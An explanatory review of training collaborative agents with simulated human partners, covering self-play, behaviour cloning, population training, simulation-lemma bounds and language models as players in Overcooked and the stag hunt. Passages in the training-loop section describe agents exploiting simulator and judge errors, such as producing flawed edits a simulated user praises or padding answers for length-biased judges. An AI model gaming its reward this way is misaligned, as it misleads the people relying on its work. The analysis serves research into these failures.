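# Language Models as Simulated Human Partners for Training Collaborative Agents

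## Why collaborative agents are trained with simulated humans

A collaborative agent is a computer program that shares a task with a person. It may be the second player in a cooperative game, a robot that clears the table while someone else washes up, or a chat assistant that helps with a draft. Such an agent, the collaborator, has to fit its actions to its partner's, and it learns to do this through practice. Practice with people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually train the collaborator with a simulated human, another program that takes the person's place. Since 2023 that program has often been a large language model. Researchers had used other kinds of simulated humans before then, and they hoped language models would fix the problems with those earlier versions.

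### The cooking game

Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, each cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, and once the soup has cooked for 20 time steps, they fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points for both cooks, regardless of how much each contributed.

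The game has five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination a counter separates them, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit the fast method is to pass onions across the middle counter, which is not obvious to a newcomer.

The points are the reward, the number that training tries to raise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and reinforcement learning is trial and error over a great many games, with changes to the policy that make well-rewarded actions more likely. Write π for the collaborator's policy and μ for the partner's. The pair's score is the total reward they can expect over a game of H steps:

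S(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

For a fixed partner μ, the policy π with the highest score is the best response to that partner, but it may be a terrible response to a different one. This matters because people usually have no prior experience with the agent they are working with. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when a person and an agent work well together without having practiced together.

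### What goes wrong with self-play

The easiest partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. In self-play, one policy controls both sides, and training maximises S(π, π). Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, which gives some reason to hope that it would produce good teammates too.

Carroll and colleagues use a toy example to explain why the hope fails. In a competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent picks a move that would earn it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human blunders. In a cooperative game, the program plans for a perfect partner and picks a branch that would earn 8 points, but the human slips and the team gets 1. Competition also exposes a program to more new situations during training. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that competing copies keep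 creating new situations by finding weaknesses in each other. Once two cooperating copies have found something that works, however, neither gains by trying anything else.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores perfectly with its copy, but two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The only sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play never picks it.

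In the kitchen, self-play agents' private habits also caused problems with human partners. In a layout called Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents used only the top pot, while people use both. The agent would wait for soup from the top pot while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, agents had settled on moving either clockwise or anticlockwise and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

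How much of this is due to conventions is open to dispute. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and then swapped partners. In Counter Circuit, the average score fell from 163 when an agent played with a copy of itself to 59 when it played with a stranger, or from about eight soups to three. In Cramped Room, the score barely changed. They then retrained the agents, still only with copies, but started the training games from positions that had come up between mismatched pairs. The Counter Circuit score with strangers rose to 140. They conclude that most of the failure comes from positions that an agent never saw in training and cannot handle, and that clashes of convention play a smaller part. That seems right for most kitchens. In Coordination Ring, though, where the direction of travel is a real convention, 71 points of the original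 118-point gap between copies and strangers remained after this retraining.

### The price of practice with people

Training collaborative agents with people from the start would take too long and cost too much. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each agent for a billion time steps. A game with a human participant lasted 300 steps, or one minute, so training one agent with a person would take 3.3 million games, or more than six years of continuous play. Participants earned an average of $10.74 for a 20-game session, and at that rate a single training run would cost about $1.8 million. The person would also spend much of the training playing with an agent that had not yet learned the basics of the cooking game.

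For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 usable recordings of games between pairs of people, each about 1,200 steps long. That is thousands of times too little data to train a collaborator on directly, but it may be enough to build a rough model of a person, which the collaborator can then practise with for as long as necessary.

### Simulated humans before language models

The simplest such model comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a network on recorded human play to predict what a person would do next in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues trained one of these models for each kitchen, then trained a collaborator as an approximate best response to it. They recruited 60 people, who each played with one type of agent. The collaborator trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent, and higher than agents from a small population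 that had trained together. It used both pots and gave way in the corridor when that made sense.

The result is less solid than its fame suggests. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the person mostly stood in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, they report that the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The clones were crude. They sometimes walked into an obstacle repeatedly, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place. They cooked poorly in the two hardest kitchens, where the collaborator's advantage also vanished. They did not adapt to their partner, whereas real people worked out an agent's quirks within a single game.

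Strouse and colleagues used no human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, is a form of population training, in which the collaborator practises with many different partners so that it does not come to depend on one partner's habits. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, which gave the agents different conventions. They saved three snapshots of each agent, taken before training, at half its final reward and at the end of training, to stand in for beginners, middling players and experts. They then froze these partners and trained a collaborator as the best response to the whole collection. When the collection held only the fully trained experts, deliveries in tests with a cloned human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

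In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play collaborator delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a model trained to imitate people, and participants preferred it to both. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". However, the collection of partners used to train the collaborator includes no human data. Its beginners are networks that have not learned yet, and they may not behave like confused people. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large population of partners, and that the method would produce poor partners for tasks that people approach differently from how the reward describes them.

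A third approach generates new partners to fill the gaps between the available ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a generative model of partners. One network reads a recorded game and compresses the player's style into 16 numbers. A second network takes a set of these numbers and the game so far, and produces the player's next action. Sampling a new set of numbers creates a new partner, often a blend of players in the recordings. The recordings can come from people or from simulated populations, and with a few human games the designer can sample mainly from the numbers that correspond to human styles.

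Eighty people played with the resulting collaborators in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a harder kitchen where a wrong ingredient can spoil the soup. In the average scores below, "diverse population" means a population whose members earned extra reward during training for differing from each other.

| Partner during training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
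| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, from that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Diverse population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, from the diverse population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Combining simulated and human games worked best in both kitchens, although its lead over the cloned human in the harder one could be due to chance. More surprisingly, the cloned human easily beat Fictitious Co-Play, the reverse of the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues used a smaller population, 8 agents instead of 32, but this probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because going from 8 to 32 raised deliveries by only about a sixth in the simulated tests by Strouse and colleagues. The choice of kitchens probably matters too, since human data seem to help more where there are more ways to play.

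GAMMA still depends on the quality of the simulated population it generates partners from, which Liang and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". One population never learned to use tomatoes in the harder kitchen, and the partners that GAMMA generated from it did not use them either.

### Whether the partner has to be human at all

Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that training with a cloned human helps only because its erratic behavior puts the collaborator in more varied positions, not because it resembles people. They thought this unlikely, but proposed testing it by training one self-play agent on arbitrary kitchens and seeing whether it learned habits general enough to work with people.

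Jha and colleagues ran essentially that experiment, using a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself for three billion steps. When paired with real people, it outscored agents from population training, and people rated it above every other method compared. Self-play can therefore work rather well across a vast number of kitchens, even though it fails when training uses only one.

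In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained by self-play across many kitchens still form distinct conventions, so the problem of partners remains. They used a population of these differing agents as partners to train a new collaborator, again across many kitchens. In a study with 73 people, the new collaborator outscored the self-play agent and several population methods in two kitchens where neither agent had trained. That study included no collaborator trained on human data, so it does not show how much a good model of a person would add.

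A designer may therefore be able to train an agent for the soup-cooking game without simulated humans that resemble people. But the game is an easy case because all the players want the same thing, the reward is known in advance, and a partner has only six possible actions. Training in more kitchens gives an assistant no practice at helping someone with a letter, because that person has a purpose the assistant cannot see, may state it badly, and may change it halfway through.

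### What language models offered

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It produces whole passages by repeating this prediction. The models used to simulate humans have billions of adjustable numbers, set by training on enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people. A prompted simulator is a general model that is given text telling it to play a human, such as a description of a kitchen and an instruction to act as a hurried cook. A fine-tuned simulator has been trained further on chosen records of what people did or said, which changes the model itself. Experiments are needed to find out which makes the better training partner, and it is not always the more realistic one.

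Among earlier methods, behaviour cloning needs recordings of people doing the same task, and Fictitious Co-Play needs a simulator of the task and a lot of computing. A language model prompted to simulate a person needs only a paragraph of instructions. It has some knowledge of how people behave from its training text, can converse, and can supply a population of partners if given different instructions.

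Zhang and Soh (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*. They described the situation and its history in text, added a multiple-choice question about what a person would think, and recorded the model's probability for each answer. In one set of questions, people had watched a robot succeed or fail and then rated their trust in it. GPT-3.5, with no training on such data, predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.159 for a model built for this task. Zhang and Soh compared predictions with people's answers in these tests but did not train a collaborative agent.

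They also found that the models made mistakes with distances and numbers, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt could change the answer. Language models have improved a lot since, so the numerical mistakes may matter little now. Another finding is more relevant to training. When human raters disagreed about whether a robot's behaviour was appropriate, GPT-3.5's answers varied less than the humans' did, with only about 65 per cent of the entropy. A simulated human that gives the typical answer too often exposes the agent to too narrow a range of behaviour, which was also the problem with self-play.

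Whether language models can take the person's place in training depends on three questions: whether the simulated human acts like a person, whether a collaborator trained with it does better with real people, and whether the simulator's errors about people pass to the collaborator. A good answer to one does not settle the others. For example, the simulated cooks cloned from human play in 2019 walked into obstacles, but training with them still seems to have helped.

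## The training loop and how an error in the simulated human reaches the agent

A collaborative agent learns from a simulated human by repeating a short routine many thousands of times. No real person takes part in the routine, so the simulator's errors about people can end up in the trained policy. The amount of harm depends on the task and on which errors the simulator makes.

### One round of training

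For example, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several chat assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One conversation went as follows.

1. A program drew a goal and hid it from the assistant. The goals came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model had summarised what each person wanted.
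2. The simulated user, which had the goal in its prompt, wrote a message. (In most versions of the experiment, the opening message was the real person's.)
3. The assistant replied, with only the messages so far to go on. The two alternated until the simulated user ended the conversation or each had taken five turns.
4. Two other language models, acting as judges, received the conversation and the goal, and each gave a score from 0 to 10. The average was the reward.
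5. A learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make replies from high-scoring conversations more likely. The simulated user stayed the same.

The algorithm made its adjustments after every 320 conversations, and a full run took about 300 such rounds, or roughly 100,000 conversations.

This kind of task has a hidden goal, unlike the soup-cooking game, where both players know what earns points. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, study such tasks as assistance games, in which both players earn the same reward but only the human knows at the start what earns it. In their game, a person builds a house in a world like the one in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that has not seen the plan tries to help. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant has to infer the plan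 from what the human does.

Two learning algorithms are common for the last step. One, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward is still to come. It makes actions more likely if they turn out better than predicted and less likely if they turn out worse. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, often 20 per cent, because the data come from games played with the old policy.

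Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Suh and colleagues used, does not use the second network. It runs several episodes from the same starting point and compares each score with the group's average. If five conversations from one opening score 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, the average is 6. Training then makes the assistant's replies in the first conversation less likely and those in the last two more likely, while the middle two have no effect. All five need the same persona, which is the description of character or habits in the simulator's prompt. Otherwise the assistant would be penalized for getting an impatient user, who is harder to please.

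A collaborator can also fail for reasons unrelated to the simulated human. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their building assistant with PPO, it contributed nothing to the house on average, and careful tuning raised its contribution only to 7 per cent. They think the assistant learned early on that most blocks it placed were wrong, and so stopped placing them. Their own algorithm learns to predict the human's actions and the reward, then searches ahead. With the same simulated human, a network trained to imitate players, it produced an assistant that contributed 27 per cent and cut the number of blocks the simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

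### The human as part of the environment

Let H stand for the human's policy and T for the number of steps. The collaborator's objective is the expected return J(π, H), which is the pair's score from the cooking game, now averaged over the possible goals as well. The collaborator has no control over H, so from its side the human is one more feature of the environment, like the position of the stove. Suppose that in situation s the collaborator does a and the human does b, and write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that s′ follows. The collaborator chooses only a. As Liang and colleagues write it out, the environment that the collaborator faces has the transition function

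P_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b H(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here s includes as much of the history as the human responds to. If a simulator Ĥ replaces the human, P_H becomes P_Ĥ, and the collaborator trains in a different environment even though the rules of the task are the same. For example, people in a corridor might step aside nine times out of ten, while the simulator does so only half the time. The corridor is then blocked half the time during training, so the collaborator may learn to take a longer route, which wastes time with real people.

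Carroll and colleagues measured how much such errors hurt a collaborator's performance. They split their recordings of human play in two and cloned a simulated human from each half. One clone was used for training, and the other replaced the real person in tests. They also trained a collaborator directly with the test clone to show how well a collaborator could do with a perfect simulator. The collaborator trained with the other clone scored lower, and they attribute the difference to that clone's inaccuracy. Errors in the human model could hurt a planning program much more, because it got stuck when its partner did not act as predicted.

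### How much a small error can cost

This loss can be bounded. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If there are only two possible actions, it is the difference in how often each policy takes the first one. Suppose the distance between the real and simulated humans' action probabilities is at most ε after every history the pair reaches, and each step's reward is between 0 and R.

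Now imagine two games side by side, one with the person and one with the simulator. The collaborator is the same and so is the luck. As long as the two histories are identical, it is possible to match up the random choices so that person and simulator act differently with probability at most ε. The chance that the games have diverged by step t is then at most tε. Before they diverge, both games pay the same. Afterwards, they can differ by at most R per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most tεR, and adding up the steps gives

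|J(π, H) − J(π, Ĥ)| ≤ εR(1 + 2 + … + T) = εR · T(T + 1)/2

For T = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the ceiling is 2.1 points out of a possible 20.

That is the gap for one fixed policy. Training, however, picks the policy π̂ that does best with the simulator, while the designer wants the policy π* that does best with the person. Call the ceiling B. Then

J(π̂, H) ≥ J(π̂, Ĥ) − B ≥ J(π*, Ĥ) − B ≥ J(π*, H) − 2B

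The first and last steps apply the ceiling to each policy in turn. The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π̂ with the simulator. The best response to the simulator therefore loses at most 2B with the real human, which is 4.2 points in the example.

Reinforcement learning researchers know this result as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve it by noting that games which have already diverged cannot diverge again. This lowers 2.1 to about 1.97. They also prove that no tighter bound is possible in general, using a world with two states, one that gives 1 point per step and one that gives nothing and has no exit. The worst case is a task in which one wrong move ends all further reward. Mistakes do less damage in most kitchens, since a cook who walks the wrong way loses a few steps and recovers.

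*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) proves a similar result for population training. A collaborator's score with a person stays close to its score with any member of the population that acts enough like that person. The population therefore needs only one such member, provided the collaborator does well with that member.

The ceiling is often too high to be useful. No policy can lose more than RT points, and the ceiling reaches that level once ε is 2/(T + 1). That is an error of 9.5 per cent for 20 steps and 0.5 per cent for the 400-step games in the simulated tests by Carroll and colleagues. Their crude clones are very unlikely to have been that accurate, but training with them seems to have helped. The problem is worse in conversation, where an action is a whole message. Two people who want the same thing will rarely word it identically,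 so ε is close to 1 unless messages with the same effect count as the same action.

The quadratic growth in T also depends on when the task gives rewards. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a quadratic bound for chat assistants and argue from it that errors in a simulated user compound rapidly over a conversation. Their bound allows for a reward at every turn, but their training loop gives a single score at the end. With only a final score, only the last term of the sum remains, and the bound becomes εRT, which is linear in the number of turns.

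### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The ceiling requires ε to be small after the histories the trained collaborator produces. Researchers usually measure a simulator's accuracy on recordings of people working with each other or with an older assistant, and these may contain quite different histories. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this distinction explicit in its version of the lemma, which averages the error over the situations the policy itself visits.

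Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial point, which the agent then learns to revisit. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated user who accepts a badly flawed edit to a document and compliments the assistant on it, where a real person would ask for a revision. Suppose that one in a hundred edits in the recordings is flawed like this, and that the simulator is perfect on the rest. Its average error on the recordings is then at most 1 per cent. But if flawed edits are easier to produce than good ones and earn the same reward, the assistant may learn to produce them every time, and the simulator's error on the assistant's edits could be close to 100 per cent.

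Reinforcement learning tends to find the simulator's errors because it searches for whatever scores highest with the simulator. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator's mistakes raise its score, and the search favors it either way. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, note that this rewards a collaborator for seeking out situations unlike those in games between people, which are the situations where a model of human play has the least data. Suh and colleagues raise the same concern about their fine-tuned simulator. As the assistant changes during training, it can steer conversations to points where the simulated user no longer writes like a person.

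Mistakes that make people look worse than they are cause a different problem. If the simulated user gets annoyed at every clarifying question, the assistant stops asking and never reaches the conversations in which a real person would have answered helpfully. Checking the simulator only where the trained agent goes would miss this problem, so the guarantee of 2B also needs the simulator to be accurate along the path of the best policy π*.

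As one remedy, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant that never sees more than a turn or two ahead may not learn to ask questions that only help later.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt, a standard game for studying trust, shows in a single step which errors matter. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt the stag, each earns 5. A hunter who hunts the stag alone earns 0. A hunter who chooses the hare earns 1 whatever the other does.

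If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, the agent earns 5p on average by hunting the stag and 1 by hunting the hare, so the stag is the best response only when p is above 0.2. The table shows the result of training with one partner and then playing with another.

| Simulator's p | Person's p | Agent learns to hunt | Expected from training | Earned with the person | Best possible with the person |
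|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Stag | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 (hare) |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Stag | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 (stag) |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | Stag | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1 (hare) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Hare | 1 | 1 | 2.5 (stag) |

In the first row, the simulator is off by 0.2, and the agent earns half of what it would have earned by hunting hares. In the second row, the error is twice as large but does no harm, because the stag is still the right choice, even though the agent earns much less than it expected. The size of an error therefore matters less than whether it changes the best response. Size still limits the harm, since an error that only just crosses the threshold, as in the third row, barely reduces what the agent earns.

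The agent in the fourth row is the most troubling for testers. It earns 1 point both in simulation and with people, so comparing the two results would show no sim-to-real gap. Yet it gives up 1.5 points every time it plays. To find the loss, a tester would have to try a different agent with the same people. The game has since become a test for language models as partners, partly because slightly misjudging the other player's trust can lead to the wrong choice.

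In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in two robot tasks. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, none of them language models. They trained robot policies with each model, then tested every policy with versions of all the models fitted to separate recordings. No standard measure of realism reliably identified the best training partner. In the handover task, a widely used measure of how closely generated movements match real ones gave the worst partner the best score in every version they tried.

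On the motorway, the simulated drivers that had learned from data crashed in 45 to 63 per cent of cases. Policies trained with these erratic drivers still performed fairly well with the careful rule-based drivers, while policies trained with the careful drivers performed badly with the erratic ones. Training with drivers that moved at random produced poor policies. Surprisingly, when the test partner was one particular kind of rule-based driver, policies trained with five other models outscored the policy trained with that same kind of driver.

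A true best response cannot lose in this way, at least when the training and test partners are identical. Training probably had not found the best response, and the other partners were probably easier to learn from. If so, a simulated human determines both which policy is best and how easily training finds it. However, Jiang and colleagues tested only in simulation. Their overall ranking also weights random and realistic drivers equally, which favours policies trained for erratic traffic.

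### Partner, source of examples or judge

A language model can enter the training loop at three different points, and its errors reach the agent by a different route from each.

| Use of the language model | When it runs | Delay during training | What an error changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live partner | At every turn of every episode | The agent waits for each reply | How the environment responds |
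| Source of recorded games | Once, before training | None | The examples that the agent copies |
| Judge of the result | Usually once per episode | A wait at the end | The reward |

A live partner takes the most computation because it has to respond to whatever the collaborator does. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language-model agents, describes training with such partners for travel planning, persuasion and clarifying what a user wants. In Suh and colleagues' work, each run took about three days on eight graphics processors, two of which were used for the simulated user.

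The time a language model takes to reply is a bigger problem in a fast game. At a tenth of a second per reply, one model would need more than three years for the billion steps of a Fictitious Co-Play run, about half as long as a person would need. Its main advantage over a person is that a designer can run thousands of copies at once. Introducing the language model late in training may also help. Carroll and colleagues got their best results by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the simulated human, and the same schedule would let an agent learn to carry onions before it trains with the language model.

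Using recorded games avoids waiting for the language model during training. The language model plays a fixed number of games in advance, and a small, fast network learns to copy it. The copy can then serve as a practice partner or as the collaborator itself. Copying is a weaker way to train a collaborator, because the agent picks up the player's mistakes instead of learning to work around them. In simulated tests by Carroll and colleagues, an agent that only imitated people generally scored better than self-play agents, but worse than one trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated person. Recordings also do not react to what the agent does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor trained on flawless lessons. If the tutor makes a mistake, the student's confusion leads to a conversation unlike any in its training, and the tutor may make further errors.

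A judge does not affect how the partner behaves, so its errors do not build up from turn to turn. If a judge's score for a whole conversation is never off by more than half a point, the policy it scores highest is at most one point worse than the true best, however long the conversation lasts. But training will exploit a judge's habits just as it exploits a partner's. Language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, for example, so an assistant can learn to pad its answers. Suh and colleagues guarded against this by using different judges for their benchmark tests than for training. Using one model as both partner and judge is also risky, because a model that is too easily satisfied as a simulated user could also score those conversations too highly.

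## Language models as players in coordination games

A language model can play a grid game only through a program that translates between the game and text. At each decision, the program describes the state of the game in a prompt, matches the model's reply to a legal move and makes that move. The details of this translation affect how the model plays and how much it resembles a person.

### Turning a game into text

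The prompt can describe the state with coordinates, distances or a picture. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, considered all three for a stag hunt on a grid and chose distances, because a small model given coordinates might get the geometry wrong before it reached the decision. Their prompt gives four distances, from each hunter to the stag and to its nearest hare, counted in squares moved across and down. Two layouts with the same four distances look identical to the model, even if the hare is on the way to the stag in one and in the opposite direction in the other. A picture would show the difference, but the model would have to find the animals in it.

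In Overcooked, *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives the model the rules, a description of the kitchen and a list of its own earlier actions. The model chooses a whole task from a list, such as picking up an onion from a particular dispenser, and a script works out the steps across the grid.

The model's performance depends heavily on the script. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent without one, in which a small language model, Llama 2 13B, had to choose every step itself. It kept getting stuck, failed to pick things up and missed every order. The model plays much better with a script, but the movements of a simulated human built this way follow that script. It will not hesitate in a corridor as a person might unless the programmer adds that behaviour, and corridors are where self-play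 agents and people got in each other's way.

Justus and Baber ask the model what its target should be, stag or hare, and require exactly one word in reply. This makes the answer easy to match to a move, but leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning first. *Rationality Check!* (2025), a benchmark of rational decision-making, tells the model to act as a human player in the stag hunt, calls the two options F and J, lists the results of earlier rounds and asks for the model's thinking before its choice. This wording seems better for simulating a human because it invites a typical player's choice, whereas asking what the target should be invites the best one. The neutral letters also make the model less likely to repeat textbook advice about the stag hunt.

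The last setting is temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The model gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, and at temperature τ it chooses that answer with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Suppose a model answers "Stag" 60 per cent of the time and "Hare" 40 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it answers "Stag" 69 per cent of the time, and at 0 it always does. Justus and Baber set the temperature to 0 to make the answers consistent. They also set top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely words, to a high value to keep the answers varied, but this has no effect at temperature 0 because the model always picks the most likely word. If 60 per cent of people would hunt the stag, a simulator at temperature 0 can at best hunt it every time, so it cannot reproduce the variation between people.

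### Experts and ordinary players in the stag hunt

Justus and Baber tested whether a prompted language model could take a person's place in the stag hunt. Their game has two hunters, one stag and two hares on a 5×5 grid, with 5 points for catching the stag together and 1 for catching a hare. They took 15 layouts from an earlier study, in which 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and two expert judges had chosen a target in each layout. They then gave the same layouts to Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

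They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two players agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each chooses the stag. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Player | Stag choices out of 150 | Same choice as the experts | κ with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges | 68 | – | – |
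| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 55 | 119 | 0.58 |
| Human participants | 87 | 79 | 0.07 |

The small Llama answered "Stag" almost every time and matched only 10 per cent of the experts' hare choices.

The published results contain two discrepancies, though neither changes the overall pattern. The counts add up to 150 decisions per player, but 30 people choosing in 15 layouts would make 450, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also says that Llama 70B chose the hare slightly too often, but the reported precision and recall imply that the model chose the stag slightly more often than the experts did.

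Justus and Baber's figures support their conclusion that the larger models are credible stand-ins for human experts, but not their conclusion that the models can serve as proxies for human decision-making in general. Llama 70B made the experts' choice 80 per cent of the time, while the ordinary participants did so only 53 per cent of the time, so a model that agrees with the experts probably disagrees with many of the participants' choices. The paper does not report how often the models and the participants agreed, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If their departures from the experts were unrelated, Llama 70B and a participant would agree in 0.80 × 0.53 + 0.20 × 0.47 = 52 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

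The paper describes both large models as outperforming the human baseline. That would be desirable in a collaborator, but a simulated human should also make the mistakes people make. If the participants disagreed among themselves, no simulator could agree closely with all of them. A good simulator would match the share of people who choose the stag in each layout. It cannot do this at temperature 0 unless everyone makes the same choice.

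The mismatch could harm training. If the simulator chooses "Hare" in a layout where half of people would hunt the stag, the collaborator learns to settle for hares, as in the earlier stag hunt example.

#### Cautious and bold hunters

In their second experiment, Justus and Baber added a sentence to the prompt, such as "You are risk averse." They summarised the answers with a risk index:

φ = (hare choices − stag choices) / all choices

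The index runs from −1, for a player who always hunts the stag, to 1, for one who always takes the hare. A player counts as risk-seeking below −0.2 and risk-averse above 0.2. With no instruction about risk, the index calculated from the counts in the table is 0.01 for Llama 70B, 0.27 for Mixtral and −0.16 for the human participants. Mixtral is therefore risk-averse by this measure, while the participants lean towards risk-seeking.

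The extra sentence had the intended effect on both models. In the paper's example, the model's hunter is five squares from the stag, its partner is one square from the stag, and each is two squares from a hare. Adding the instruction changes the answer from "Stag" to "Hare". A designer could use this to build a varied set of training partners, perhaps in the same proportions as the risk-minimising, neutral and cooperative participants that the earlier study identified.

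However, the index only counts hares and stags, so a simulator could match the participants' index exactly and still hunt the stag in different layouts than they did. People's caution may also depend on the situation, such as how far away the partner is, and a general instruction to be cautious may not reproduce that. The experiment shows that a designer can control how cautious the simulator is overall, but not that the resulting range of behaviour matches the range among people.

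#### Comparing paths by eye

In the third experiment, the models moved across the grid. At every step, the model received the positions of things around it, for example that the stag was four cells to the right and one cell down, and had to reply with a direction or "STAY". Ten people played nine games each in the same environment. Justus and Baber then plotted some of the paths and judged that those of Llama 70B and Mixtral looked human.

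The researchers did not measure similarity numerically, and they compared the models with only one chosen participant. The test is also easy to pass on such a small grid. There are only five shortest routes to a stag four cells across and one cell down, so two hunters who pick the same target will often take similar paths, however they chose it.

The other hunter in these games followed a script, which the paper describes inconsistently. In the description of the method, the hunter heads for a hare 70 per cent of the time, but in the description of the results, it prefers the stag. With rewards of 5 for the stag and 1 for a hare, pursuing the stag has the higher expected reward in both cases, but a person's choice could still depend on what the partner seemed likely to do.

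The printed payoffs are also unusual. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1 point, and the partner who takes a hare gets nothing. In the usual version, as in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the lone stag hunter gets nothing. The printed payoffs would remove the dilemma, since hunting the stag would never earn fewer points than taking the hare. They are probably a misprint, because in the prompts, catching a hare earns 1 point.

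Justus and Baber did not train a collaborator with any of these models. They list that as future work, along with a direct comparison between the models and human participants.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Agashe and colleagues tested language models as players in four cooperative games without training them on any of the games. In Overcooked, two copies of GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the five standard kitchens. They scored 160 in Counter Circuit, where the best trained pair scored 140, but only 140 in Coordination Ring, where trained agents scored 191. GPT-3.5 averaged no more than 67 in any kitchen. The comparison somewhat favors the language models, because a script handled GPT-4-turbo's walking, while the trained agents had to learn to walk.

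GPT-4-turbo also played with the cloned humans that Carroll and colleagues had made from recordings of people. It outscored a collaborator trained with a cloned human in nine of the ten combinations of kitchen and starting position. That is impressive for a model with no practice, but each of its scores comes from a single game, and no real people took part.

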